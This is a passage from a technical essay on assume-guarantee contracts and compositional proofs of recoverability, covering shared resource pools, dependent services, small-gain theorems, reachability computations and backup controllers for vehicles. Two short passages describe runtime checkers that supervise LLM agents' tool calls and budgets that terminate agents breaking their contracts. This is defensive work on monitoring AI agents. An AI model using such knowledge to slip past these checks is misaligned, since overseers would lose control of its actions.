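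A repair depot, for example, might assume that the machine never sends a second call before the first repair, and guarantee a repair within three steps of every call. If the machine breaks the assumption, the depot owes it nothing. One can therefore add every behaviour outside A to G without changing which modules meet the contract. With contracts in this form, the two main operations are simple:

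- **Refinement.** (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ contains A₁ and G₁ contains G₂. A module that meets the refined contract accepts at least as many environments and promises at least as much, so it can replace any module that met the original.
- **Composition.** Two contracts together guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂. Their joint assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where ¬ stands for all other behaviours. The outside world then has to supply only those assumptions that the two modules do not already supply to each other.

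According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), composing the modules' contracts yields the strongest contract that the system satisfies when each module meets its own contract.

These contracts constrain behaviours one at a time, so a module that meets a contract still meets it after losing behaviours, even the only one that leads to recovery. Lamport remarks in *Proving Possibility Properties* that a logic such as his own TLA, whose formulas describe single behaviours, cannot express possibility. He still considers possibility worth proving as a check on the model. For example, a model of a cash machine and its user would be wrong if it made pressing a button impossible.

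### Contracts on sets of behaviours

One remedy is to let a contract constrain a module's whole set of behaviours. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) defines a contract as a pair of sets of modules, the acceptable environments and the acceptable implementations. Its main example is the computer security requirement that a secret input must not influence a public output. No single run can reveal a leak, so checking for one requires comparing two runs that have the same public input but different secrets.

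Recoverability can be written this way too. For every run of the system and every moment in it, some run of the system must match it up to that moment and reach the recovery set afterwards. The runs must record states as well as events, because the depot with one versatile mechanic and the depot with two specialists produce the same sequences of events.

Such contracts are hard to write down and compute with. *Hypercontracts* gives finite descriptions for "downward-closed" sets of modules, where removing behaviours from a member always gives another member. The recoverable systems do not form such a set. The paper also describes interval contracts, which list the behaviours a module must have and those it may have, much like must and may moves. But it defines the composition of two interval contracts only if all the modules and environments involved have the same list of required behaviours.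 A machine and a depot with different duties would not normally meet this condition.

### A named recovery procedure

The other remedy is to choose one way of recovering and promise that it works. Such a contract has the form "once recovery is ordered, be recovered within k steps, and stay recovered until the order to resume." This is a property of single runs, and a run that breaks the first half does so at a definite moment, k steps after the order. The promise is therefore also a safety property, so the usual assume-guarantee rule applies to it.

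If a system meets such a contract in an environment that satisfies the assumption, it is recoverable, because from any reachable state one can order recovery and wait k steps. This argument also requires that the order can be given in every state and that time can pass. A module that did not accept the order, or that prevented time from passing, would satisfy the contract without ever recovering. Both requirements concern what a module is certain to be able to do, so the engineer has to check them as must moves.

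The clock also lets the assume-guarantee rule reject the depot that takes calls but never repairs, which earlier passed both checks. Suppose the machine's private *wait* becomes a *tick* that all modules share, and the assumption requires a repair before the third tick after a call. The depot can produce the sequence *call*, *tick*, *tick*, *tick*, which the assumption does not permit, so it now fails the second check.

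A named procedure can also be much shorter to describe than the module. Describing the queue of up to 100 jobs with may and must moves took 101 states. A contract only needs to guarantee that the queue will be empty within 100 steps if no new jobs arrive and the worker serves one job per step.

The second half of the promise, to stay recovered, matters when several modules have to recover together. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, study contracts built from initial conditions, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often. Two conditions that each hold infinitely often may never hold at the same time. In their example, an emergency braking system moves the car only when there is neither an urgent condition nor a warning. An earlier study had assumed that each of the two signals clears infinitely often, but the signals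 could then alternate forever and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both are clear at the same time infinitely often. The two heaters that were never off together had the same problem. If each module stays recovered once it has recovered, the whole system is recovered when the last module recovers.

Some recoverable systems cannot satisfy a contract that names a recovery procedure and a bound k. If a communication channel can lose a message any finite number of times, a way back always exists, but no k is large enough. The engineer must find a procedure that works from every reachable state and write any help it needs from other modules into the assumption. A contract can therefore fail even when the module is recoverable, because the procedure was badly chosen or k was too small. A contract that holds guarantees more than recoverability, because the module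 recovers whatever its environment does within the assumption.

Recent work on AI agents uses contracts of a similar form. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) checks an agent's calls to external tools against contracts such as "every trigger is eventually followed by its response". The checker distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption, so engineers can tell whether the agent or its environment caused the failure. While the agent runs, the checker blocks only actions that break a contract permanently. A missing response could still come, so the checker reports it only when the session ends. A deadline would let it report the failure earlier. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) builds a procedure into the contract itself, as a controller that acts between the agent's calls. In some contracts the controller only waits, while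 in others it corrects problems or ends the contract by a fixed routine.

### A token for the ten-unit pool

Jobs A and B share the pool of 10 units. A needs 8 units to finish and B needs 7. Each job keeps its units until it finishes, so the system cannot recover from the ten states in which A holds at least 4 units and B holds at least 3.

The simplest contract would give each job a fixed cap. To rule out the ten states, it would have to limit A to 3 units or B to 2. The capped job could then never finish, so any unit it drew would be lost to the pool for good. This is worse than having no contract, because even the capped job's first unit would lead to a state with no return. Aircraft computers use something like caps. Rushby describes "partitioning", which protects applications that share a processor or a network as if each had its own. But each share has to be large enough for its application,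 which here would take 15 units. *Agent Contracts* (2026) also sets fixed resource budgets, for AI agents, and terminates an agent automatically for violating its contract. Termination would be a recovery procedure for jobs that return their units when aborted, but A and B return theirs only by finishing.

A contract with a single token avoids the problem. A may hold more than 3 units, and B more than 2, only while holding the token. A job takes the token together with the unit that puts it over its limit, and keeps the token until the job finishes. If A has the token, B holds at most 2 units, so A can reach the 8 it needs because 8 + 2 = 10. If B has the token, A holds at most 3, so B can reach 7 because 7 + 3 = 10.

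The contract does not forbid any state from which the jobs could have recovered:

| Token | Units held by A | Units held by B | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| with A | 4 to 8 | 0 to 2 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| with B | 0 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

These add up to 47, which is all 57 states of the pool minus the ten with no return.

During recovery, the token's holder finishes first and the other job second, while a job that holds nothing stays idle. If the token is free, either job can go first. A job that holds a units and needs 8 makes 8 − a draws and one return. If both jobs hold something, recovery therefore takes (9 − a) + (8 − b) = 17 − a − b moves. The worst case is (1, 1), which takes 15 moves, so the two jobs can be guaranteed to return everything within 15 moves of the order.

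In general, if the pool has N units and the jobs need p and q, the limits without the token are N − q for the first job and N − p for the second. The contract states each team's limit, so the team can work without knowing anything else about the other job.

Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010), in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress*, used the same idea to verify a larger design. Units of a resource circulate through a tree-shaped network, and a token called the "privilege" allows a node to accumulate them. They wrote one contract for a node and one for a network, then showed that joining a node to two networks that meet the network contract forms a larger network that also meets it. The proof therefore covers trees of any size. It shows that some node gets served again and again, as long as no request exceeds the available units. This is weaker than recoverability,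 because it doesn't guarantee service to every node and a node may keep its units forever.

With more than two jobs, a single token forbids some recoverable states. Suppose a third job, C, needs 6 units. Limits of 2 units for A and 1 each for B and C ensure that whoever holds the token can finish. But they forbid the state in which A holds nothing and B and C hold 2 units each. C could finish from that state with 4 of the 6 free units. Any other limits that let the token holder finish also forbid some recoverable state.

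### The banker's algorithm and a fixed order

The banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s, allows all of these states. A central allocator records what each job holds and the most it may need. Before granting a unit, it looks for an order in which every job could still finish. It picks a job whose remaining need fits into the free units, counts that job's units as returned, and repeats with the remaining jobs. If jobs remain but none fits, the request waits.

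For A and B alone, the allocator permits exactly the 47 recoverable states, as the token does. It also handles new jobs better. A new job that holds nothing can always go last, provided its need does not exceed the whole pool, whereas under the token contract it may lower every job's limit. But the allocator has to track the needs and holdings of every job. In a world model it would be a module connected to all the others, and it works only if the jobs declare their needs in advance.

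Acquiring locks in a fixed order prevents deadlock without an allocator. In the circular wait, making both processes take lock 1 first removed the deadlock. The same rule works for any number of locks because the process holding the highest-numbered lock in use can only be waiting for a higher one, which must be free, so some process can always proceed.

Units in a pool are interchangeable, so they have no natural order, but we can number them. We reserve units 1 to 3 for A and units 9 and 10 for B, and let both jobs use units 4 to 8. Each job must take its reserved units first and then the shared ones in ascending order. A must then hold unit 4 to have more than 3 units, and B must hold it to have more than 2. Unit 4 therefore serves as the token, and the allowed states are the same 47 as before.

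### Services that need each other

Services X and Y can each restart only if the other is running. X's contract might guarantee that X restarts, assuming Y does, and Y's contract might guarantee that Y restarts, assuming X does. Under the composition formula, the joint guarantee is that both restart or neither does. The joint assumption is that at least one of them restarts, which the outside world must ensure.

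An independent start-up source can do so. Suppose a small store of backup settings, Z, can start without help within 2 steps of the recovery order. X can restart within 5 steps once Z is running, and Y within 4 steps once X is running. The time bounds add up along the chain:

| Module | Relies on | Own bound | Running after the order within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | nothing | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| X | Z | 5 steps | 2 + 5 = 7 steps |
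| Y | X | 4 steps | 7 + 4 = 11 steps |

The general method gives each module a whole-number rank and lets its recovery contract assume the recovery only of modules with lower ranks. Here Z has rank 0, X has rank 1 and Y has rank 2. Ranks cannot decrease forever, so every chain of assumptions ends at a module that recovers without relying on another. If a module relies on several others, it must wait for the slowest, so its total recovery bound is its own bound plus the largest of their total bounds.

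The sum is valid only if nothing fails again in the meantime, because Z has to keep running until X is up, and X until Y is up. The contracts should therefore assume that no new fault occurs for 11 steps. Each bound can also depend on how much has gone wrong. In the AWS outage, for example, a bound for the server manager would have needed an explicit limit on the number of lapsed leases it covered.

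Ranks are too strict for modules that need each other at different stages, but deadlines can handle this case. Suppose there is no Z, but X can start in a reduced mode with its old settings within 2 steps of the order. Y can start within 3 steps once X is in that mode, and X can switch to normal operation within 4 steps once Y is running. The three promises have deadlines of 2, 5 and 9 steps after the order. X and Y rely on each other, but the first promise relies on nothing and each later promise relies only on one with an earlier deadline.

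The deadlines must start from the order. If X's contract only requires it to restart within 5 steps of Y, and Y's only requires it to restart within 5 steps of X, both can stay down forever without breaking either contract.

AGREE, a tool for checking the designs of aircraft and similar systems, applies this discipline automatically. To prove a component's assumption at some time step, it may use any component's guarantees from earlier steps, but from the current step it may use only the guarantees of components that come earlier in a fixed order (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015, *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*). Without the order, if two components feed each other and each guarantees a positive output when its input is positive, their guarantees could be used to justify each other's assumptions in a circle.

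Backes and colleagues used AGREE on a flight control system with four redundant computers. On a laptop, AGREE proved the system's contract from the computers' contracts in 7 seconds, and a computer's contract from those of its parts in 115 seconds. The contracts concern safety, and one of them rules out a kind of recovery by requiring an actuator signal to stay failed once a computer has marked it as failed. A recovery set for this system would therefore have to include states with fewer than four working signals, as long as the aircraft remains controllable.

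### Finding assumptions automatically

An engineer who writes a contract for one module has to guess what the others will provide. Rushby suggests calculating the weakest environment in which the module can keep its promise. When the module is a concrete state machine, an algorithm called L\* can do this by learning an automaton from examples. To prove that M1 and M2 together have a safety property, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

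1. Test M1 against short sequences of environment events, and build a small automaton A that permits the harmless ones.
2. Check M1 together with A. If the property fails, A permits a harmful sequence, so correct A and repeat the step.
3. Check whether M2 behaves within A. If it does, the proof is complete.
4. If it does not, take a sequence of M2's that A forbids and try it on M1. If the property fails, the system has a real error. Otherwise, A was too strict, so add the sequence and return to step 2.

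For designs that are not yet concrete, Rushby proposes a version in which a person writes the assumptions and a model checker finds the gaps. His example is a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker compares the results. He began with no assumptions and added one each time the model checker found a way for the pair to deliver a wrong answer unnoticed. Four assumptions were enough, including one for the surprising case where the two healthy processors receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result. This case also suggested improving the design by having the processors pass their inputs to the checker too, so that it can detect the difference.

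These methods also work for a recovery contract with a time limit, because a missed deadline is a safety violation. Suppose A's team requires job A to finish within 5 steps of drawing its fourth unit. The learned assumption would include the condition that the other job holds at most 2 units when A draws its last one. A's team would then have this limit, which was missing from A's own model.

The methods do not apply to the mere existence of a way back, which no set of permitted sequences can guarantee. The closest equivalent for recoverability would be the set of all environments in which the module stays nonblocking. The conflict preorder compares these sets.

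When the other modules already have contracts, one can also calculate a missing module's contract directly. Incer and colleagues call this operation the "quotient". Given a contract for the whole system and one for the part that exists, it returns the least demanding contract for the rest. Narter and colleagues compute quotients for contracts with "always" and "infinitely often" clauses. In their braking example, they start from the car and a target for its behaviour and derive what the supervisor has to do.

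Removing variables that the missing module cannot observe is the hard part. The exact result may not be expressible in the same kind of formula, so the procedure sometimes returns a stricter contract than necessary. Any module that meets this contract is guaranteed to work, but the contract may exclude others that would also work. Running time can also rise quickly with the number of variables removed. In one family of test problems with true-or-false variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes.

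### Invariants for the safety part

The token contract requires that the jobs stay within their limits (safety) and that the token's holder finishes (progress). Engineers usually prove safety with an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every move preserves, and that implies the desired property. For a large system, the invariant can be very complicated because every move of every module must preserve it.

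Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divide this work among the modules. They give each module a contract and search for a local invariant that only the module's own moves have to preserve. Together, the local invariants form an inductive invariant of the whole system. They tried the method on two distributed database protocols, including an industrial one used at MongoDB that no existing automatic tool could handle. They found an invariant for the MongoDB protocol semi-automatically.

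For the pool, three local conditions are enough:

- Job A holds at most 3 units or has the token.
- Job B holds at most 2 units or has the token.
- At most one job has the token.

If A held 4 units and B held 3, both would need the token, which the third condition rules out. The three conditions therefore exclude all ten states with no return, and proving this does not require listing the pool's 57 states.

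How the parts are grouped before such a check can matter as much as the method. In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) checked a database protocol in which a manager and several participants agree to commit a transaction. With ten participants, a standard model checker had not finished after an hour and 48 million states. When they divided the model into four components, the check took 92 seconds and never needed more than 261,002 states. Regrouping the components can shorten the time further, so their tool tries several promising groupings in parallel.

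The pool's invariants would still hold if A took the token and never drew another unit. To prove that the holder finishes, the engineer needs a number that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of units the holder still has to draw. A's contract must also require A to keep drawing, and the pool's contract must require the pool to hand over a free unit when the holder requests one.

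## Modules with continuous dynamics

The jobs that shared a pool held whole units, so an engineer could count the states from which there was no return. Many modules of a world model will instead track quantities such as temperature, voltage or speed, which can take any value in a range. These modules have no finite list of states to search, and a system may keep getting closer to its target without ever reaching it exactly. Much the same couplings break recoverability as before, but engineers look for them with inequalities.

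### Modules that disturb each other

Let x1 and x2 be the deviations of two modules from their targets, for example the temperatures of two neighbouring rooms. In each time step they change as follows, where the prime marks the next step:

x1′ = 0.5·x1 + k·x2

x2′ = 0.5·x2 + k·x1

The number k measures how strongly each module disturbs the other. The pair counts as recovered when both deviations are small, say below 0.01. The model contains no choices, so each state has only one future, and a pair that can recover is certain to recover.

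Alone, each module halves its deviation at every step and passes its check. To see what the pair does, add and subtract the two equations:

x1′ + x2′ = (0.5 + k)·(x1 + x2)

x1′ − x2′ = (0.5 − k)·(x1 − x2)

The sum and the difference both shrink to zero only if 0.5 + k and 0.5 − k lie between −1 and 1, so |k| must be below 0.5. With k = 0.6, a pair that starts at (1, 1) moves to (1.1, 1.1), then to (1.21, 1.21), and keeps moving away from zero.

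This calculation uses both modules' equations, whereas the small-gain test needs only one number from each team. Suppose the team for module 1 knows only that |x2| stays below some bound b. Then |x1′| ≤ 0.5·|x1| + |k|·b, and after many steps |x1| is at most about |k|·b / (1 − 0.5) = 2|k|·b. The factor 2|k| is the module's gain. Module 2 has the same gain, so a bound of b on x2 gives a bound of 2|k|·b on x1, which in turn gives a new bound of (2k)²·b on x2. If the loop gain (2k)² is below 1, the bounds shrink with each pass around the loop, and both deviations go to zero. A first bound exists because the larger deviation never grows when |k| is below 0.5. Since (2k)² < 1 exactly when |k| < 0.5, the test gives the right answer for every k.

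It does less well if we flip the sign of one coupling, so that x2′ = 0.5·x2 − k·x1. Squaring and adding the two equations now gives

x1′² + x2′² = (0.25 + k²)·(x1² + x2²),

so the pair recovers whenever k² < 0.75, or |k| is below about 0.866. With k = 0.6, it goes from (1, 1) to (1.1, −0.1) and then to (0.49, −0.71), and keeps shrinking. But a gain records only the size of an influence, not its direction, so the test still demands that |k| be below 0.5. It rejects every system between 0.5 and 0.866, although all of them recover.

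The teams can avoid this false alarm if each publishes, along with its gain, a formula for how the square of its module's deviation changes. Module 1's formula contains the term k·x1·x2 and module 2's contains −k·x1·x2, so adding the formulas cancels these terms. Control theorists call an energy-like function such as the squared deviation a storage function. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) combines related "storage certificates" of single modules into a certificate for a network of infinitely many modules.

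### Small-gain theorems for networks

In a larger network, influences travel round many loops, and a gain may be a function instead of a fixed number. Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, prove a theorem for this case. They give each safety requirement an indicator, a number that is negative when the system violates the requirement. Each indicator has a lower bound, which is the worst of four terms:

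- the effect of the starting state, which fades with time
- the effect of the other indicators, passed on through gain functions
- the effect of outside disturbances
- a constant.

The theorem mainly requires that the combined gains around every simple cycle of influences (a loop that visits no indicator twice) shrink any violation. The worst indicator in the network then has a lower bound of the same kind, without the term for mutual influence. If there are no disturbances and the constants are zero, any violation fades away. This holds for every run, so it is a stronger guarantee than recoverability.

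As with the dependency graphs of infrastructure components, only cycles matter. If the influences form no cycles, the theorem requires no condition on the gains. Wang and colleagues restrict the condition to negative values of the indicators, whereas some earlier theorems also imposed it on positive values. The restriction suits controllers that intervene only when something gets too close.

The cycle test can give the wrong result when influences add up, as they do in many models, because the theorem's bound takes only the largest single influence. For example, three modules might follow x1′ = 0.5·x1 + 0.3·(x2 + x3), and the same for the other two. Each module has a gain of 0.6 from each neighbour, so the loop gains are 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.6³ = 0.216, both below 1. Yet the sum of the three deviations grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at every step. Applying the test correctly requires bounding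 x2 + x3 by twice the larger of the two. The gains then double to 1.2, and the test fails.

The number of cycles can also be a problem. Ten modules that all influence one another have 1,112,073 simple cycles. When the gains are plain numbers, a tool does not have to list every cycle, because taking logarithms of the gains turns the search for a bad cycle into a standard shortest-path problem.

Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to mobile robots that avoid one another and fixed obstacles. Each robot follows its commanded velocity, plus a push that works like a compressed spring and acts only when something is too close. Such controllers had worked in experiments, but nobody had proved when they were safe, and they fail in some scenarios. One condition in the analysis is that robots start to repel each other at more than (1 + Nλ)/(2λ) times the minimum distance they must keep, where N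 is the number of robots and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the push between robots. With λ = 0.5, this factor is 2.5 for three robots and 6 for ten, so a team tuning one robot has to know how many others there will be.

Other recent work does not require a known model. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) constructs a partial "barrier certificate" for each module and combines them with small-gain reasoning. A barrier certificate assigns each state a number, low for the initial states and high for the unsafe ones, such that the system can never move from the low side to the high side. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) treats networks of monotone modules, in which starting from a higher state never leads to a lower one later. Barrier certificates prove that a system stays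 out of a set, not that it returns to one. They still help with recovery, because a system that can recover only from some states has to stay within those states.

### Modules that share an actuator

Modules can interfere even if neither affects the other's state. Suppose two machines each follow x′ = 1.2·x + u, where x is the deviation and u is a correction. Without a correction, the deviation grows by 20 percent per step. Both corrections draw on the same power supply, which limits them to |u1| + |u2| ≤ 1.

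A machine that has the whole supply to itself can bring |x| to 1.2·|x| − 1, which is less than |x| exactly when |x| is below 5. A team that checks one machine alone will therefore report that the machine can recover from any deviation below 5. Together, the two teams' reports cover a square of states with sides of 10 and an area of 100.

For the pair, let s = |x1| + |x2|. However the machines divide the supply, s′ is at least 1.2·s − 1, so once s is 5 or more, it never falls below 5. If s is less than 5, the machines can divide the supply in proportion to their deviations, and 5 − s then grows by 20 percent per step until both deviations reach zero. From (2, 2), this takes nine steps. The pair's recoverable states form a diamond with an area of 50, half that of the square. The state (4, 3) passes both teams' checks, but no sequence of corrections can bring the pair back from it.

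The simplest contract gives each machine half the supply for good. Each can then recover from deviations below 2.5, so the contract covers a square with an area of 25, a quarter of the original. Both fractions fall quickly as more machines share the supply:

| Machines | Share of the separately approved states from which all can recover | Share covered by a fixed even split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
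| 3 | 1/6 | 1/27 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 1/3,125 |
| 10 | 1/3,628,800 | 1/10,000,000,000 |

With ten machines, the separate checks and the even split are both almost useless. In either case, the full model is recoverable only if something keeps it inside the diamond, much as the token kept the two jobs out of the ten states they could not return from.

### Contracts with adjustable terms

An adjustable split does much better. A machine with a share b of the supply can recover from any deviation below 5b. Its team can prove this once, for every b between 0 and 1, without knowing anything about the other machine. When recovery begins, a coordinator chooses b for the first machine and leaves 1 − b for the second. It needs

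|x1|/5 < b < 1 − |x2|/5,

and such a b exists exactly when |x1| + |x2| is below 5. Together, the adjustable contracts therefore cover the whole diamond. At (4, 0.5), for example, any b between 0.8 and 0.9 works, while the even split fails. The coordinator can keep the same split until both machines have recovered.

*Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) defines such a parameterised contract as an assumption with a parameter, a guarantee with a parameter, and a function that gives the second parameter for each value of the first. The two rooms fit this form, since each room's function turns a bound b on its neighbour's deviation into a bound of 2|k|·b on its own. The small-gain test is passed if applying the two functions in turn always gives a smaller number. Kim, Arcak and Seshia proved a small-gain theorem for parametric contracts, but it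 applies only in discrete time, as *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) points out.

For larger systems, a computer can choose the parameters. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020), a module's assumption is a set of disturbances, and its guarantee is a set of states and a set of control inputs. The contract is satisfiable if some controller keeps the module within the guaranteed sets for all the assumed disturbances. The paper checks this with convex programs, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle reliably. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) develops the method further. The modules must be linear, and because the programs search over only one form of controller, they may miss a contract that another controller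 could satisfy.

### Circular contracts in continuous time

The examples so far move in steps, so any failure has a first step. Circular rules such as McMillan's rely on that first step. In continuous time, there is no next moment, and a failure may have no first moment.

Let x1 and x2 both start at 0, and let x1 grow at the rate √x2 and x2 at the rate √x1. Module 1's contract assumes that x2 stays at 0 and guarantees that x1 does too. Module 2's contract swaps the two variables. Each module meets its contract, because its variable stays at 0 as long as its input is 0. But the variables can also follow the path x1 = x2 = t²/4, which satisfies both equations because t²/4 grows at the rate t/2, which is also its square root. On this path, both guarantees hold at time 0 and fail at every later time, so neither fails before the other.

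Saoud, Girard and Fribourg developed contracts for continuous time from 2018 onwards, and *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) continues this line of work. The remedy is to require more of each module. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) explains the difference between two notions:

- **Weak satisfaction.** If the assumption holds up to time t, the guarantee holds at least up to time t.
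- **Strong satisfaction.** If the assumption holds up to time t, the guarantee holds at least up to time t + δ, for some positive δ.

Strong satisfaction makes the circular argument valid again. If both guarantees hold at the start, they hold up to time δ, then up to 2δ, and so on. The same δ must work at all times, because otherwise the steps could shrink, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯, and the argument would never cover times past 1.

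Proving strong satisfaction directly can be awkward, but *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) gives a shortcut. The engineer relaxes the assumption to allow inputs up to a distance ε outside it, and shows that the module still satisfies the contract weakly. If the inputs can change only at a limited rate, they need some time δ to move by ε, and the guarantee continues to hold during that time. The square-root modules fail this test, as they should, because any input above 0, however small, sets them moving.

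These contracts can also express a recovery deadline. Their guarantees may change with time, so an engineer can require a deviation to stay within a band that narrows until it lies inside the recovery set.

### Computing reachable sets in parts

The diamond was easy to find because the machines were simple. For more complicated systems, engineers compute backward reachable sets. The backward reachable set of a target is the set of states from which a controller can bring the system into the target at a given time. If the target is the recovery set, the system can recover by that time from any of these states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the most general method, solves an equation on a grid of states and can handle nonlinear systems with disturbances. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is how many numbers describe a state. *Generating Formal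 Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) reports that the standard method is intractable beyond about five dimensions and uses a neural network instead.

*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) computes a set for each module and then combines the sets. The modules may share some state variables, but each has to evolve independently of the others' private variables. For instance, a simple car model with two position coordinates and a heading splits into two modules, each with one of the coordinates and the heading.

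Whether the combined set is correct depends on the task and on whether the modules share a control input. The following results are for a fixed time and no disturbances:

| Task of the controller | Modules share no control | Modules share a control |
|---|---|---|
| Bring all modules into their targets | exact | can be wrong |
| Bring at least one module into its target | exact | exact |
| Prevent all modules from being in danger at once | exact | exact |
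| Prevent every module from being in danger | exact | can be wrong |

Modules that share a control may need contradictory settings of it. This is a problem if all of them have to succeed, but not if only one does, because the control can then be set to suit that module. Recovery of the whole usually means recovery of every module, so it belongs in the first row.

To check whether the system can reach the target at some moment within an hour, Chen and colleagues combine the modules' sets separately for each moment and then merge the results. Checking each module over the whole hour and then combining the answers can give a wrong result, even without a shared control, because the modules may arrive at different moments, like the two heaters that were never off together. For a fixed time, the results are exact unless disturbances affect several modules. In that case, the results may omit some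 states from which the system can recover, but they don't include any from which it can't.

Computing in parts saves a lot of time. For the car, with 251 grid points per dimension, the direct computation took about 80 minutes, while computing in parts took about 30 seconds. A model of a quadcopter near hover has ten dimensions and splits into three modules, with four, four and two dimensions, that share no controls. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) puts the full grid at 9.76 × 10¹⁶ points. Visiting each point once, at a billion points a second, would take about three years. A four-dimensional module has 5.76 million points, and computing its safe set took 5,797 seconds. A faster version, which starts from an earlier solution, took 143.6 seconds. It helps most when a team keeps revising its model. When the estimate of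 the wind changed, the faster version updated the set in 42.3 seconds, compared with 5,752 seconds for the older method.

### Leaking corners

Control engineers call the errors in the "can be wrong" cells of the table "leaking corners". The shared power supply is an extreme example. Combining the two machines' separate results gives the full square, which wrongly includes the four corners outside the diamond. This error is dangerous because recovery is reported as possible where it is not.

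*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a vehicle that moves in a plane and has a limited total speed. Suppose the top speed is 1, the target is a square with sides of 2, and the vehicle has one unit of time. If each coordinate is checked separately, it can start up to 1 outside the target, so the combined set is a square with an area of 16. But to reach the target from a corner of that square, the vehicle would have to move at full speed along both axes at once, which adds up to a speed of about 1.41. The true set therefore has rounded corners and an area of about 15.1. This error is small and disappears if the vehicle gets more time, but more time would not help the machines, because their deviations grow.

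Researchers have proposed several repairs, including one by Lee, Chen and Tomlin (2019) for removing leaking corners. Another method compares the control inputs that each module can accept, but according to He and colleagues it works only for one kind of decomposition and a single control input. Their own method is more general. For each state, it computes a value for each module, which is zero or less if the module can reach its target in time. It then gives all the control to the module with the worse value and estimates how much the other module's value worsens. If the other module still does at least as well as the first, the combined answer is correct; otherwise, the state is a leaking corner.

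The method then recomputes the values in full dimension, starting only from the leaking corners it has found and moving outwards to neighbouring grid points until the values stop changing. It assumes that each connected patch of leaking corners contains a state where the two modules' values are equal. In tests with two and six dimensions, the repaired sets matched those from a direct computation.

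Sometimes it is enough to know whether an answer can be trusted. Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) break a complex task into a tree of reachable sets and check whether each set is too large or too small. If the tree has no leaking corners, their method guarantees that the controller can complete the task.

### Vehicles with a backup controller

A recovery procedure can also be software. Many designs for autonomous vehicles pair a main controller, often based on machine learning and hard to verify, with a simpler backup. A monitor checks the level of risk at regular intervals and switches to the backup when the risk is too high. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) uses four levels, "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". In the paper, a system is recoverable if it never becomes "bad" and, whenever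 it drops to "safe", it is back at "safer" a fixed number of checks later. This definition is a recovery contract in which the backup controller is the procedure and the number of checks sets the deadline.

If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves one metre between checks and could enter and leave a "bad" state unobserved. Nigam and Talcott define three tests of whether the interval is short enough. The strictest requires that the level changes at most once between checks. A weaker one allows brief changes to a neighbouring level, and the weakest only rules out an unnoticed visit to "bad". An interval that passes one test also passes any weaker test.

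Any of the three is enough for their main theorem, provided that the vehicle cannot jump past "safe" to a worse level between two checks. The system is then recoverable exactly if it recovers on time in every run that starts at "safe", so a tool has to examine only one recovery period instead of endless journeys. The tool searches for a counterexample using symbols in place of particular speeds and positions, so finding none proves the result for the whole range. With a check every 0.1 seconds, it produced these results, among others:

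| Scenario | Deadline | Recovers on time? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, perfect sensor | 4 checks | no | 27 s |
| Pedestrian crossing, perfect sensor | 5 checks | yes | 621 s |
| Pedestrian crossing, sensor error up to 12.5% | 5 checks | yes | 637 s |
| Pedestrian crossing, sensor error up to 33% | 5 checks | no | 104 s |
| Following a car that brakes at up to 2 m/s² | 2 checks | yes | 43 s |
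| Following a car that brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 4 checks | no | 1,126 s |
| The same, with emergency braking as the backup | 2 checks | yes | 38 s |

Nigam and Talcott also had to revise the definition of "recovered". At first, "safer" required a certain distance from the crossing, measured in seconds of travel. The tool found a counterexample in which the vehicle was moving very slowly half a metre from the crossing, where the levels almost coincide. The proof succeeded after they also counted very low speeds and large distances as "safer".

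For the crossing with a perfect sensor, the weakest test of the checking interval passed in 172 seconds, which completes the proof. For emergency braking, the tests of the interval ran for an hour without a result when the car in front could brake at 5 m/s², so there is no proof that the monitor would notice every dangerous moment.

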